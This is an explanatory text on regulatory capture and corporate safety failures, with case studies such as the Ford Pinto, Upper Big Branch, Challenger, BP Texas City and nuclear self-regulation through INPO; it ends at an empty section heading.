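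On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Wagons of hazardous chemicals caught fire, and officials later burned off the vinyl chloride in five of them. The repealed rule would not have prevented the accident, although many commentators and some politicians said it would have. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the safety board, pointed out within two weeks that the rule would not have applied to this mixed freight train. Only three of its wagons carried cargo classed as flammable liquid, far fewer than the rule's threshold of 70, and vinyl chloride counts as a flammable gas.

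The train derailed because a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Even a broader rule on brakes would not have prevented that, though better brakes might have reduced the number of wagons that piled up. A detector beside the track had measured the bearing at 103°F above the air temperature, but Norfolk Southern told crews to stop and inspect only above 170°F. The next detector was about 20 miles further on, and by then it was too late. No federal rule set the alarm temperature or the distance between detectors. If regulation could have prevented the derailment, it would have been through a rule of that kind.

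### Lobbying and risky mortgages

People remember these episodes because they ended in disaster, or seemed to. When an industry weakens a rule without causing harm, it rarely makes the news, so we cannot infer from famous cases whether firms that lobby are generally more dangerous. Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, economists at the International Monetary Fund, studied this question more systematically in *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012).

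"A Fistful of Dollars" matched US lenders' lobbying disclosures with records of the mortgages they made between 2000 and 2007. It compared lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules with those that did not, allowing for differences between local housing markets. The lenders that lobbied made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending grew faster, and so did the share of loans they sold to investors. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had expanded fastest. The lenders that lobbied were also more likely to receive bailout money, and their shares did unusually badly when Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced its bailout.

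The pattern is consistent with lenders lobbying so that they could take more risk, but it does not prove that lobbying caused the risk. A lender that has already decided to make risky loans has more reason to fight rules against them. Lenders that sincerely believed house prices would keep rising might both lobby and lend more, without intending to exploit anyone. The economists tried to rule out such explanations with several further tests, but lenders chose whether to lobby, and no statistical adjustment fully corrects for that. This may not matter much to a regulator, because even lobbying that has no effect is a useful warning if the firms that lobby hardest against a rule also take the greatest risks.

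### What it takes to prove capture

Some lobbying improves the law. Lawmakers cannot know how long it takes to put up thousands of radio masts unless somebody who builds them explains it, and the railways were right that they could not meet the 2015 deadline. Rules can also cost more than they are worth. When the railway regulator wrote its detailed requirements for positive train control in 2010, it estimated they would cost about twenty times as much as they would save by preventing accidents. The electronic brake rule may also have been a poor one. In 2017 a committee of the National Academies could not say whether electronic brakes performed better in an emergency than other modern systems. But firms choose what to tell lawmakers, and they have little reason to volunteer facts that support a rule they dislike.

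A weakened rule is not enough to show regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that scholars and journalists allege capture too easily, often by showing only that an industry wanted a policy and benefited from it. They ask anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required and defend that view against alternatives. The accuser must then show that the policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry sought this change and its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

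By this standard, offshore drilling is the strongest of the four cases. Companies opposed compulsory safety management for nearly two decades, the regulator gave way, and the contrast with Europe suggests that the public was harmed as a result. However, the government wanted oil revenue, which would have pushed the regulator in the same direction without any lobbying. The wording of the opioid law also meets the standard, since an industry lawyer drafted an early version and the new legal test plainly favoured distributors. But the law did not cause the collapse in suspension orders, which had already happened.

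The banking case is harder to judge. SVB's intentions are clear from Becker's statement, but it was one bank among many, and informed people with nothing to gain had also thought the $50 billion threshold too low. Raising the threshold to $100 billion is easier to defend than raising it to $250 billion. The accusation in the electronic brake case fails unless the accuser can first show that the brakes were worth their cost.

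Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Under strong capture, the regulation does more harm than good, and abolishing it may be the best remedy. None of the four cases comes close to strong capture. The Fed, the DEA and the others still prevented some harm after the industry got its way, which is a reason to repair weakened regulation rather than abolish it.

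### Why firms sometimes ask for stricter rules

Firms also lobby for rules that bind them. The imaginary factory that bought a $40 million treatment system has to charge $10 a tonne more than a rival without one. Its managers would gain from a law that made the rival buy one too.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, named this kind of alliance in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to want the same laws, because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban. Yandle argued that rules with both kinds of supporter are especially likely to pass and to last.

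The chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, DuPont opposed restrictions for about a decade. In 1986 it began to support an international limit, which governments agreed the next year in the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

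DuPont had a commercial reason to change sides. It was well placed to develop substitutes, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were still on sale. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes and, unlike a purely American rule, would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors. But the scientific evidence was also growing stronger. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. The company reversed its position later that month, days after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. The timing fits both motives, and historians still disagree about how much each mattered.

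The Montreal Protocol worked regardless of which motive was stronger, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The truck limits that Stigler studied were also strict, but they mainly protected railways from competition. A company's sincerity in asking for regulation is therefore a poor guide to whether the rule is good. Better guides are how much harm the rule would prevent and whether the company would have to change its own conduct or only its rivals would.

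## Do firms choose to cut corners or drift into it?

Silicon Valley Bank and the oil companies knew what they were asking for when they lobbied. It is often harder to tell whether a firm that broke a rule, or let a danger grow, understood what it was doing. Volkswagen's engine managers clearly understood. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX said he had not known that its software relied on a single sensor. A larger penalty can change a firm's decision to cut corners, but it has much less effect on a firm that drifts into it without deciding to.

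### Three pictures of the firm

In a 1984 essay, *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies*, Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of firm that break rules. The "amoral calculator" breaks a rule whenever doing so is profitable, as in Becker's theory. The "political citizen" normally obeys the law but resists rules its managers consider unreasonable. The incompetent organisation means to comply but fails, because its managers don't supervise people properly or keep track of what the rules require.

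Suppose an inspector's sample shows that the imaginary factory is releasing water with 15 milligrams of solvent per litre, over the limit of 10. The same result could have any of three explanations. If the factory is a calculator, its managers have compared the likely fine with the price of a filter. If it is a political citizen, they may think the limit is pointless because a plant upstream legally releases far more. If it is incompetent, the filter clogged in March and the technician who used to change it has left.

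Kagan and Scholz thought that regulators meet all three kinds of firm and need a different approach to each. They should police a calculator and advise an incompetent firm. They should explain the rule to a political citizen, listen to its objections and be willing to change a bad requirement. Treating every firm as a calculator can backfire, because managers who feel unfairly punished may stop cooperating and contest everything. But a calculator caught breaking the rules has good reason to pose as a political citizen or an incompetent firm.

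### The Ford Pinto

Ford is the most famous example of a firm that supposedly weighed the costs and chose to cut corners. Its small car, the Pinto, went on sale in 1970 with the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could crush it. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), an appeal court opinion, describes a 1972 Pinto that stalled on a Californian freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

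Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), an article by Mark Dowie, alleged that Ford delayed cheap improvements for eight years because its internal cost-benefit analysis put their cost above their benefit. The evidence was a 1973 Ford memo, whose figures the magazine reprinted in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
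| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying vehicles** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford wrote the memo for the federal road safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. It dealt with fuel that leaks when a car rolls over, not when another car hits it from behind, and it covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer in the United States. Ford took the $200,000 from the regulator's own 1972 estimate of what a death cost society. As the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), many readers were wrong to conclude from the memo that Ford had found it cheaper to pay burn victims than to fix the Pinto.

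The memo therefore did not estimate what Ford itself might pay in penalties and damages, as a firm weighing whether to cut corners would. The value it put on a life was low, but that figure came from the government. The modification would have broken even at about $690,000 a death. In 2024 the Department of Transportation valued a life at more than $13 million, or nearly $2 million in 1973 prices, and by that later standard the rule was well worth having.

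The Pinto was also less deadly than its reputation suggested. Mother Jones put the deaths at 500 or more. The regulator counted 27 people killed up to mid-1977 in Pintos that burned after rear-end collisions, and did not establish how many would have survived in another car. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) relays Schwartz's comparisons with other small cars. Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million cars each year, against 7.3 for small cars in general. But the Pinto's death rate from fires after rear-end collisions was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. The weakness that Ford's critics were complaining about is hard to see in the overall figure because most fatal fires follow other kinds of crash.

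Part of the case against Ford still holds. In a test in November 1970, a Pinto leaked badly after hitting a fixed barrier at 21.5 miles an hour. Ford's engineers identified several changes that might help, but in October 1971 Ford officials decided to wait until the regulator had settled its rule. Meanwhile Ford lobbied to delay and soften that rule, which did not apply until the 1977 models. The appeal court also described a 1971 report that recommended delaying better tank protection from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million. Because that calculation was about Ford's own money, it is better evidence than the famous memo that Ford acted as a calculator. However, the court had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the jury's verdict.

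Ford was not breaking a federal standard on rear-end collisions, because none existed in those years. It was the only manufacturer to set itself a standard, though a modest one, for its 1973 cars. When Ford recalled the Pinto in June 1978, it told the regulator that it still did not agree that the car posed an unreasonable risk (Ford, 1978).

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue that nobody at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car. Different departments followed their routines, and the Pinto was the result. When reports of fires arrived in 1973, for example, the recall staff voted unanimously against a recall. Their procedures called for either many reports or a clear link to a defect, and they had not seen the crash tests. They met again after learning of the tests, but the Pinto satisfied Ford's own standard, so they still saw no defect. This account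 explains the recall staff's conduct well, but it is less convincing about the officials who knew of the tests and the possible improvements in 1971 and chose to wait.

### Upper Big Branch

Massey Energy is a much better example of a firm that cut corners by calculation. On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 men at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) interviewed 269 people, reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents, and concluded that worn bits on a cutting machine had struck sandstone and ignited a pocket of methane. The machine was missing seven spray nozzles that should have helped cool the rock and push the gas away. The flame then reached coal dust that Massey had allowed to build up, and the explosion killed miners almost a mile away. Spreading enough crushed rock over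 the dust, a basic precaution in coal mining, would have stopped the explosion.

Massey went to great lengths to keep inspectors from finding out about its neglected sprays and dust, which suggests more than incompetence. The law requires mine operators to list every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners can read. Operators may also keep a second book, but Massey's staff recorded some hazards, including the removal of sprays, only in a private production book. At a briefing covered in Safety+Health's *MSHA*, an agency official cited three dates on which staff had recorded a problem only in the private book.

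When inspectors arrived, staff on the surface illegally warned the miners underground. The miners could then fix or hide hazards, and they changed the airflow in areas where the inspectors planned to go. Managers also threatened people who stopped work for safety reasons. When one foreman halted production to repair the ventilation, the subsidiary's president, Chris Blanchard, threatened to get rid of the whole crew. MSHA ran an anonymous hotline, but it received no complaints about conditions underground at the mine in about four years.

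Massey also used appeals. If MSHA found a "pattern of violations" at a mine, it could stop work in the affected area each time it discovered another serious violation. At the time, it counted only final citations toward a pattern, which excluded those under appeal. Operators therefore had a reason to contest citations even if they expected to lose, and Massey contested many. By early 2010, about 16,000 cases from mines across the country were waiting for a decision. Appealing is legal, so using appeals this way was gaming rather than a violation. In 2013, MSHA changed its rules so that it no longer had to wait for appeals to finish.

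A jury convicted the mine's head of security in 2011 of lying to investigators about the warnings. In 2015 another jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, of conspiring to violate safety standards, and a judge sent him to prison for a year. Blanchard, who had immunity from prosecution, gave unusually direct evidence of a calculation when he testified that Blankenship thought it cheaper to pay fines than to prevent the violations.

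Blankenship blamed the explosion on a sudden inrush of natural gas. MSHA considered this explanation and rejected it because it did not fit the path of the flame or the small amount of gas detected. MSHA had a stake in the question, since its own inspectors had visited the mine repeatedly. In a review of its enforcement, MSHA (2012) again emphasised how much Massey had concealed. An independent panel that assessed this review concluded that better enforcement might have prevented the explosion. The panel's conclusion extends some of the blame to MSHA, but it does not make Massey's conduct look any less deliberate.

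### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. NASA, a public agency, had no profits to protect, but it had promised frequent flights and was behind schedule. Many people concluded that its managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

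The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to find something similar. But in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after tracing years of engineering records, she described a much more gradual process. The engineers who designed the joint did not expect hot gas to damage the O-rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, decided that the ring would still have sealed the joint, and accepted the risk. When they found deeper damage on later flights, they did more tests, again concluded that there was a margin of safety, and accepted the added risk. By 1985, they regularly accepted damage that would have alarmed them in 1981.

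Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her view, NASA's engineers and managers were mostly following the rules. They had discussed the damage openly in formal reviews and had written waivers where the rules required them.

The reasoning was still bad. Gas had once eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut through a full radius, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Erosion meant that something was happening in the joint that nobody understood, so nobody could be sure that it would stop at a third next time.

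*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later research. All four appear in the *Challenger* case.

**Production pressure.** On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. Although NASA's procedures required engineers to prove that a flight was safe, the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe, and they could not.

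**People take past success as proof of safety.** Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96^24). The record was therefore compatible with a risk that NASA would not have accepted.

The senior officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". Each level of a large organisation summarises its work for the level above, and doubts get left out of the summary even when nobody is trying to conceal them.

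**Weakening oversight.** NASA had cut its safety staff as shuttle flights became more frequent. Nobody thought to invite a safety specialist to the discussion with Thiokol.

Drift also happens outside NASA. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But people mostly study drift after something has gone wrong, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own cases cannot show how often drift leads to an accident. Engineers routinely accept small departures from a design, and they are usually right to do so.

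### BP's Texas City refinery

The same mechanisms can operate in a company with shareholders. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that processed petrol ingredients at BP's Texas City refinery pumped liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into an old vent system, which sprayed the liquid into the open air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers close by, and injured 180.

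The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that operators had regularly filled the tower above the limit in the written procedure because they feared that too little liquid would damage the equipment. The level had been too high in most start-ups in the five years before the accident. None of those start-ups had caused an explosion, so BP had not investigated them as near misses. Engineers had proposed connecting the vent to a flare, which would have burned the vapour off safely, but the refinery's managers kept the old system.

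Managers took the fall in injuries as a sign that safety was improving. In 2004 the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, although three workers died there that year. The injury rate mostly counts common accidents such as falls and cuts. It is a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances contained so that they do not burn, explode or poison people. If a refinery with 2,000 workers cuts its injuries from 20 a year to 10 while its yearly chance of an explosion rises from 1% to 3%, its injury rate halves even though an explosion has become three times as likely. In 97 years out of 100 there will be no explosion, so the added risk will not affect the injury rate.

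A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found in 2007 that BP had made this mistake at all five of its American refineries. The oil industry was slow to learn from the finding. When the Deepwater Horizon rig's well blew out in 2010, visiting managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

Oversight was also weak. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the federal workplace safety agency had not done a planned, comprehensive process safety inspection of any oil refinery in the previous ten years.

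Texas City involved choice as well as drift. BP's executives ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after it took over the site's previous owner in 1998, and they asked for another large cut shortly before the explosion. Those orders were choices, and so were the decisions to keep the old vent. But no one seems to have compared the savings with the chance of killing 15 people and decided that the risk was worth taking. The executives saw lower costs and fewer injuries, while a survey two months before the explosion found that many of the people who worked with the ageing equipment feared a catastrophe.

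### How to tell a calculation from drift

Concealment is probably the best evidence that a firm knew what it was doing. Massey hid hazards from inspectors, whereas NASA's engineers recorded the damaged O-rings in official reviews, and Ford sent its notorious memo to the regulator. Another sign is conduct that changes when someone is watching, like the airflow at Upper Big Branch or the emission controls in Volkswagen's diesels. Prices can also reveal what a firm believes. The German banks that reported low risks on their loans charged those borrowers more interest.

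None of these signs is conclusive. Someone who cuts corners deliberately may be careful to put nothing in writing, and people who have drifted into danger may start hiding it once they realise. Boeing's engineers seem to have misunderstood parts of MCAS, but Boeing employees also agreed to describe it in a way that would attract less scrutiny. People also have reasons to prefer one explanation over the other. Executives who face prosecution would rather look ignorant than ruthless. Barkett and colleagues point out that blaming a disaster on calculation comforts everyone else, because it implies that better people would have avoided it.

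When a firm weighs the savings from cutting corners against the penalties, a regulator can change its conduct by making penalties larger or more likely or, as MSHA did in 2013, by preventing appeals from delaying the consequences. The penalties have to be large enough to affect the firm's decision. The workplace safety agency fined BP $21 million after the Texas City explosion, a record at the time but only about a thousandth of the company's profit that year. In 2009 the agency found that BP had still not fixed many of the hazards, and BP later agreed to pay another $50.6 million.

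Fines do less to prevent drift, because people who believe they are operating safely do not expect to pay one. A heavy fine may get the directors' attention, but it can also make employees reluctant to record near misses that might later count against the company. Preventing drift requires checks by people whose budgets and careers do not depend on the schedule, and protection for those who disagree. Barkett and colleagues recommend that managers answer safety objections in writing and that the objections also go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to deliver. At NASA, such a rule would have put the Thiokol engineers' advice in front of the officials who approved the launch.

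These remedies are hard to sustain. NASA set up a new safety office after *Challenger*, but the office came to depend on the programmes it was supposed to check. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

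Regulators usually cannot tell in advance whether a firm will choose to cut corners or drift into it. Independent checks are a sensible place to start because they can catch drift early and make firms that cut corners deliberately more likely to be penalized. In Gujarat, honest audits led plants to pollute less even though the researchers had not changed the fines.

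## How common is corner-cutting, and when do firms exceed the rules?

Corner-cutting was exposed at Massey by an explosion, at Boeing by two crashes, and at Volkswagen by a road test. Famous cases like these can show how corner-cutting happens, but not how common it is, because they leave out firms that cut corners unnoticed and firms that never cut corners.

Suppose two industries have 1,000 firms each. In the first, 50 firms cut corners, and each has a 10% chance of exposure over a decade. In the second, 500 firms cut corners, but each has only a 1% chance of exposure. Both industries will produce about five scandals. Corner-cutting is ten times as common in the second industry, but a newspaper reader would think the two equally honest. To estimate how many firms cut corners, we have to divide the number of scandals by the chance of exposure, which we usually don't know.

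The scandals are also an unrepresentative sample. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that exposure depended on a wide group, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, and not mainly on investors, auditors or the financial regulator. If employees matter this much, firms whose employees are afraid to talk will appear in the record less often than they should. Fear may explain why the safety hotline for Massey's mine received so few calls.

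### How much fraud stays hidden

The same economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate the chance of exposure. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, an energy trader whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen stopped auditing public companies the next year, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for old problems. Journalists and investors were also searching Andersen's former clients for similar scandals.

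Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 of these former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began by the end of November 2001, before the extra scrutiny could deter anyone, and came to light by the end of 2003. For example, if such frauds had emerged at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny would have caught only one fraud in three, assuming that the two groups were equally dishonest and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients.

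Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one in three corporate frauds is detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were misleading investors in a way that later led to a substantial lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 to account for undetected fraud gives a rate of about 10%, and Dyck and colleagues put the plausible range at 7% to 14%. By a looser measure, which counts any misstatement in the accounts beyond a clerical error, the rate was 41%.

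The method only works if Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of actual or likely misreporting from before the collapse, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, frauds emerged at similar rates in both groups. The method also assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is surely too strong, but if some fraud at these companies stayed hidden, the true rate is higher than 10%. A better reason for caution is that these are alleged frauds. The companies settled the lawsuits, so no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive.

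Financial fraud is also an imperfect guide to corner-cutting on safety. The 10% figure counts only violations, so it leaves out bare compliance and the kinds of gaming that are legal. Fraud can also enrich managers at their shareholders' expense, while a firm that skips maintenance usually saves its shareholders money, at least until there is an accident. Safety violations could be more or less likely to be exposed than fraud. Auditors check a company's accounts every year and nobody checks most of its safety decisions, but accidents such as plane crashes are much harder to hide than false invoices.

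The two kinds of misconduct overlap. In about 35% of the cases in the economists' earlier data, the company had failed to tell investors about some other breach of the law, such as price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's. This does not show that 10% of firms cut corners on safety, but the safety scandals we know about may be a minority of the total.

### Paper mills that stay far below their limits

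Unlike many of the plants in the Gujarat experiment, which polluted far more than the law allowed, American paper mills mostly stay well below their limits. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. It covered two common measures of water pollution: solid particles, and waste that uses up a river's oxygen as it decays. On average, the mills released about 30% of the solids and just under 40% of the decaying waste that their permits allowed. In a typical month, only about 1% of mills exceeded a limit.

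The mills reported these figures themselves, which is a reason for suspicion given what happened in Gujarat. But an American employee who falsifies such a report can go to prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported different figures when an inspector was present.

One explanation for much of this good behaviour is that firms leave a margin against accidental breaches. Paper mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms, often in open-air basins, and the results vary with temperature, acidity and light. Suppose the imaginary factory's solvent level also varies, with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams per litre around the managers' target. If they aim for 9.9 milligrams, just under the limit of 10, almost half of the samples will exceed the limit. If they aim for 5, only about one sample in 160 will. Managers who cared only about avoiding fines might therefore aim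 for half the legal limit, and outsiders might wrongly think they were acting out of conscience.

The mills' records fit this explanation. Nearly half of the mills broke a limit at least once during the study. Mills that typically released less than half of what they were allowed committed about half of the violations of the limits on decaying waste, so even a wide margin did not always prevent violations.

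Mills also cut their pollution further below the limits when the risk of a fine seemed to rise. In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their decaying waste by about 6% and their solids by about 8%. Few mills were breaking the limits, so most of this fall must have come from mills that were already complying. Even mills well below their limits made cuts. For decaying waste, the response was stronger at mills that ran a greater risk of an accidental breach. Solids probably fell partly because the same treatment removes both. These effects were large for fines that averaged only $32,700. Earlier, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a single fine reduced the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year.

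A margin against accidents explains why the mills' pollution rose and fell, but perhaps not why it was so low on average. Shimshack and Ward did not try to explain the low average. Some of the limits may have been lax, and a mill that releases 30% of what a lax permit allows has not necessarily made much effort.

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2005) compared 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Over three decades, tighter rules and political pressure had greatly reduced pollution and made the mills more alike, and most of them now went beyond the law in several ways. Regulation did not explain the remaining differences between mills, which had more to do with pressure from local communities and environmental campaigners and with the attitudes of each mill's managers.

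Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton call this local acceptance a "social licence". In a related paper, they note that neighbours sometimes demand more than the law does, and that a firm may give in even when the improvement is unlikely to pay for itself, though only as far as it can while staying profitable. Fourteen mills are too few to measure how much each influence matters, and pulp mills are unusually easy targets for local pressure because neighbours can smell them.

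### Two industries that tried to police themselves

Companies in the same industry can also put pressure on each other. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators of other nuclear plants realised that an accident at any one plant could get them all closed, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and spreads good practice among operators. In a detailed study published in 1994, Joseph Rees judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

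The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. But they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check their work. The association did not expel anyone for falling short in the programme's first decade.

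King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong, as were large and well-known companies.

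Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically reliable once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the safest conclusion is that they found no benefit from membership. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, among members and non-members alike. The programme may still have had benefits that emissions data could not show, such as fewer accidents.

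King and Lenox had expected that, without penalties, poor performers might join a programme to hide among better ones, and members might adopt its codes on paper without doing the work. INPO was better protected against both problems. Its own inspectors visited the plants, so operators did not grade themselves. It also had fewer members, and because the government regulated electricity prices, those members had little fear that a careless rival would undercut them.

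Above all, INPO could threaten uncooperative operators with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had nothing comparable. It was also trying to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion of chemical companies without changing what the companies released.

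The evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with non-members, but every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement INPO caused.

The hardest case for INPO's defenders is Davis-Besse, a reactor that FirstEnergy operated in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the high-pressure cooling water. The acid had been eating into the lid for years, but neither INPO's visiting teams nor the federal inspectors who worked at the plant had caught it.

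The NRC had wanted operators of reactors like Davis-Besse to check for cracks by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy would have had to shut the reactor down to check, and it persuaded the NRC to let it wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the NRC had agreed partly to spare the company expense. In 2006 FirstEnergy accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million. INPO's approach relies on honest information from the plant and a regulator willing to shut it down, and both were missing at Davis-Besse.

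The chemical industry eventually moved closer to the nuclear model. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes an industry response to the research, which said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that third parties would verify a new compulsory security programme. Andrew King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline members with the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners, and assess compliance clearly and impartially.

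### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

Limited competition had helped INPO, but starting in the late 1990s, several states opened electricity generation to competition. About half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved. The following estimates come from an earlier version in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman 2013).

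| Type of event | Change after the transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

Workers' total exposure to radiation also fell, by about 25%. The estimates of the overall change in safety events are imprecise because these events are rare. The average reactor, for example, had slightly less than one unplanned power change a year. But Hausman could rule out an increase of more than about 6% in power changes or enforcement actions. The reactors also ran more under their new owners, which gave more opportunity for things to go wrong. After Hausman adjusted for this, the falls in power changes and enforcement actions were too large to plausibly be due to chance.

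This is probably because safer operation was also more profitable. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run. In the figures Hausman cites, running costs were about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 4 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If the market price is 4 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $440,000 in profit each day it is idle, so its owner has a strong reason to prevent malfunctions that force it to shut down. A utility with regulated prices had less to lose because it could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers.

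Which reactors utilities transferred depended mainly on state law, and the transferred reactors had safety records similar to the others' beforehand. But a few of the reactors that later changed hands had been through long shutdowns in the late 1990s, so some of their improvement may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

A larger problem is that nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with the smaller events, which is reasonable for many faults but not for the one at Davis-Besse. A hole in a reactor's lid causes no fire or loss of power until it breaks through. Because an idle reactor loses money, owners have a reason to prevent breakdowns, but also a reason to postpone inspections that require a shutdown. Hausman (2014) stresses in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that the result depends on a strict regulator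 with the power to close unsafe plants, and might not hold if the rules became weaker.

### What random inspections changed

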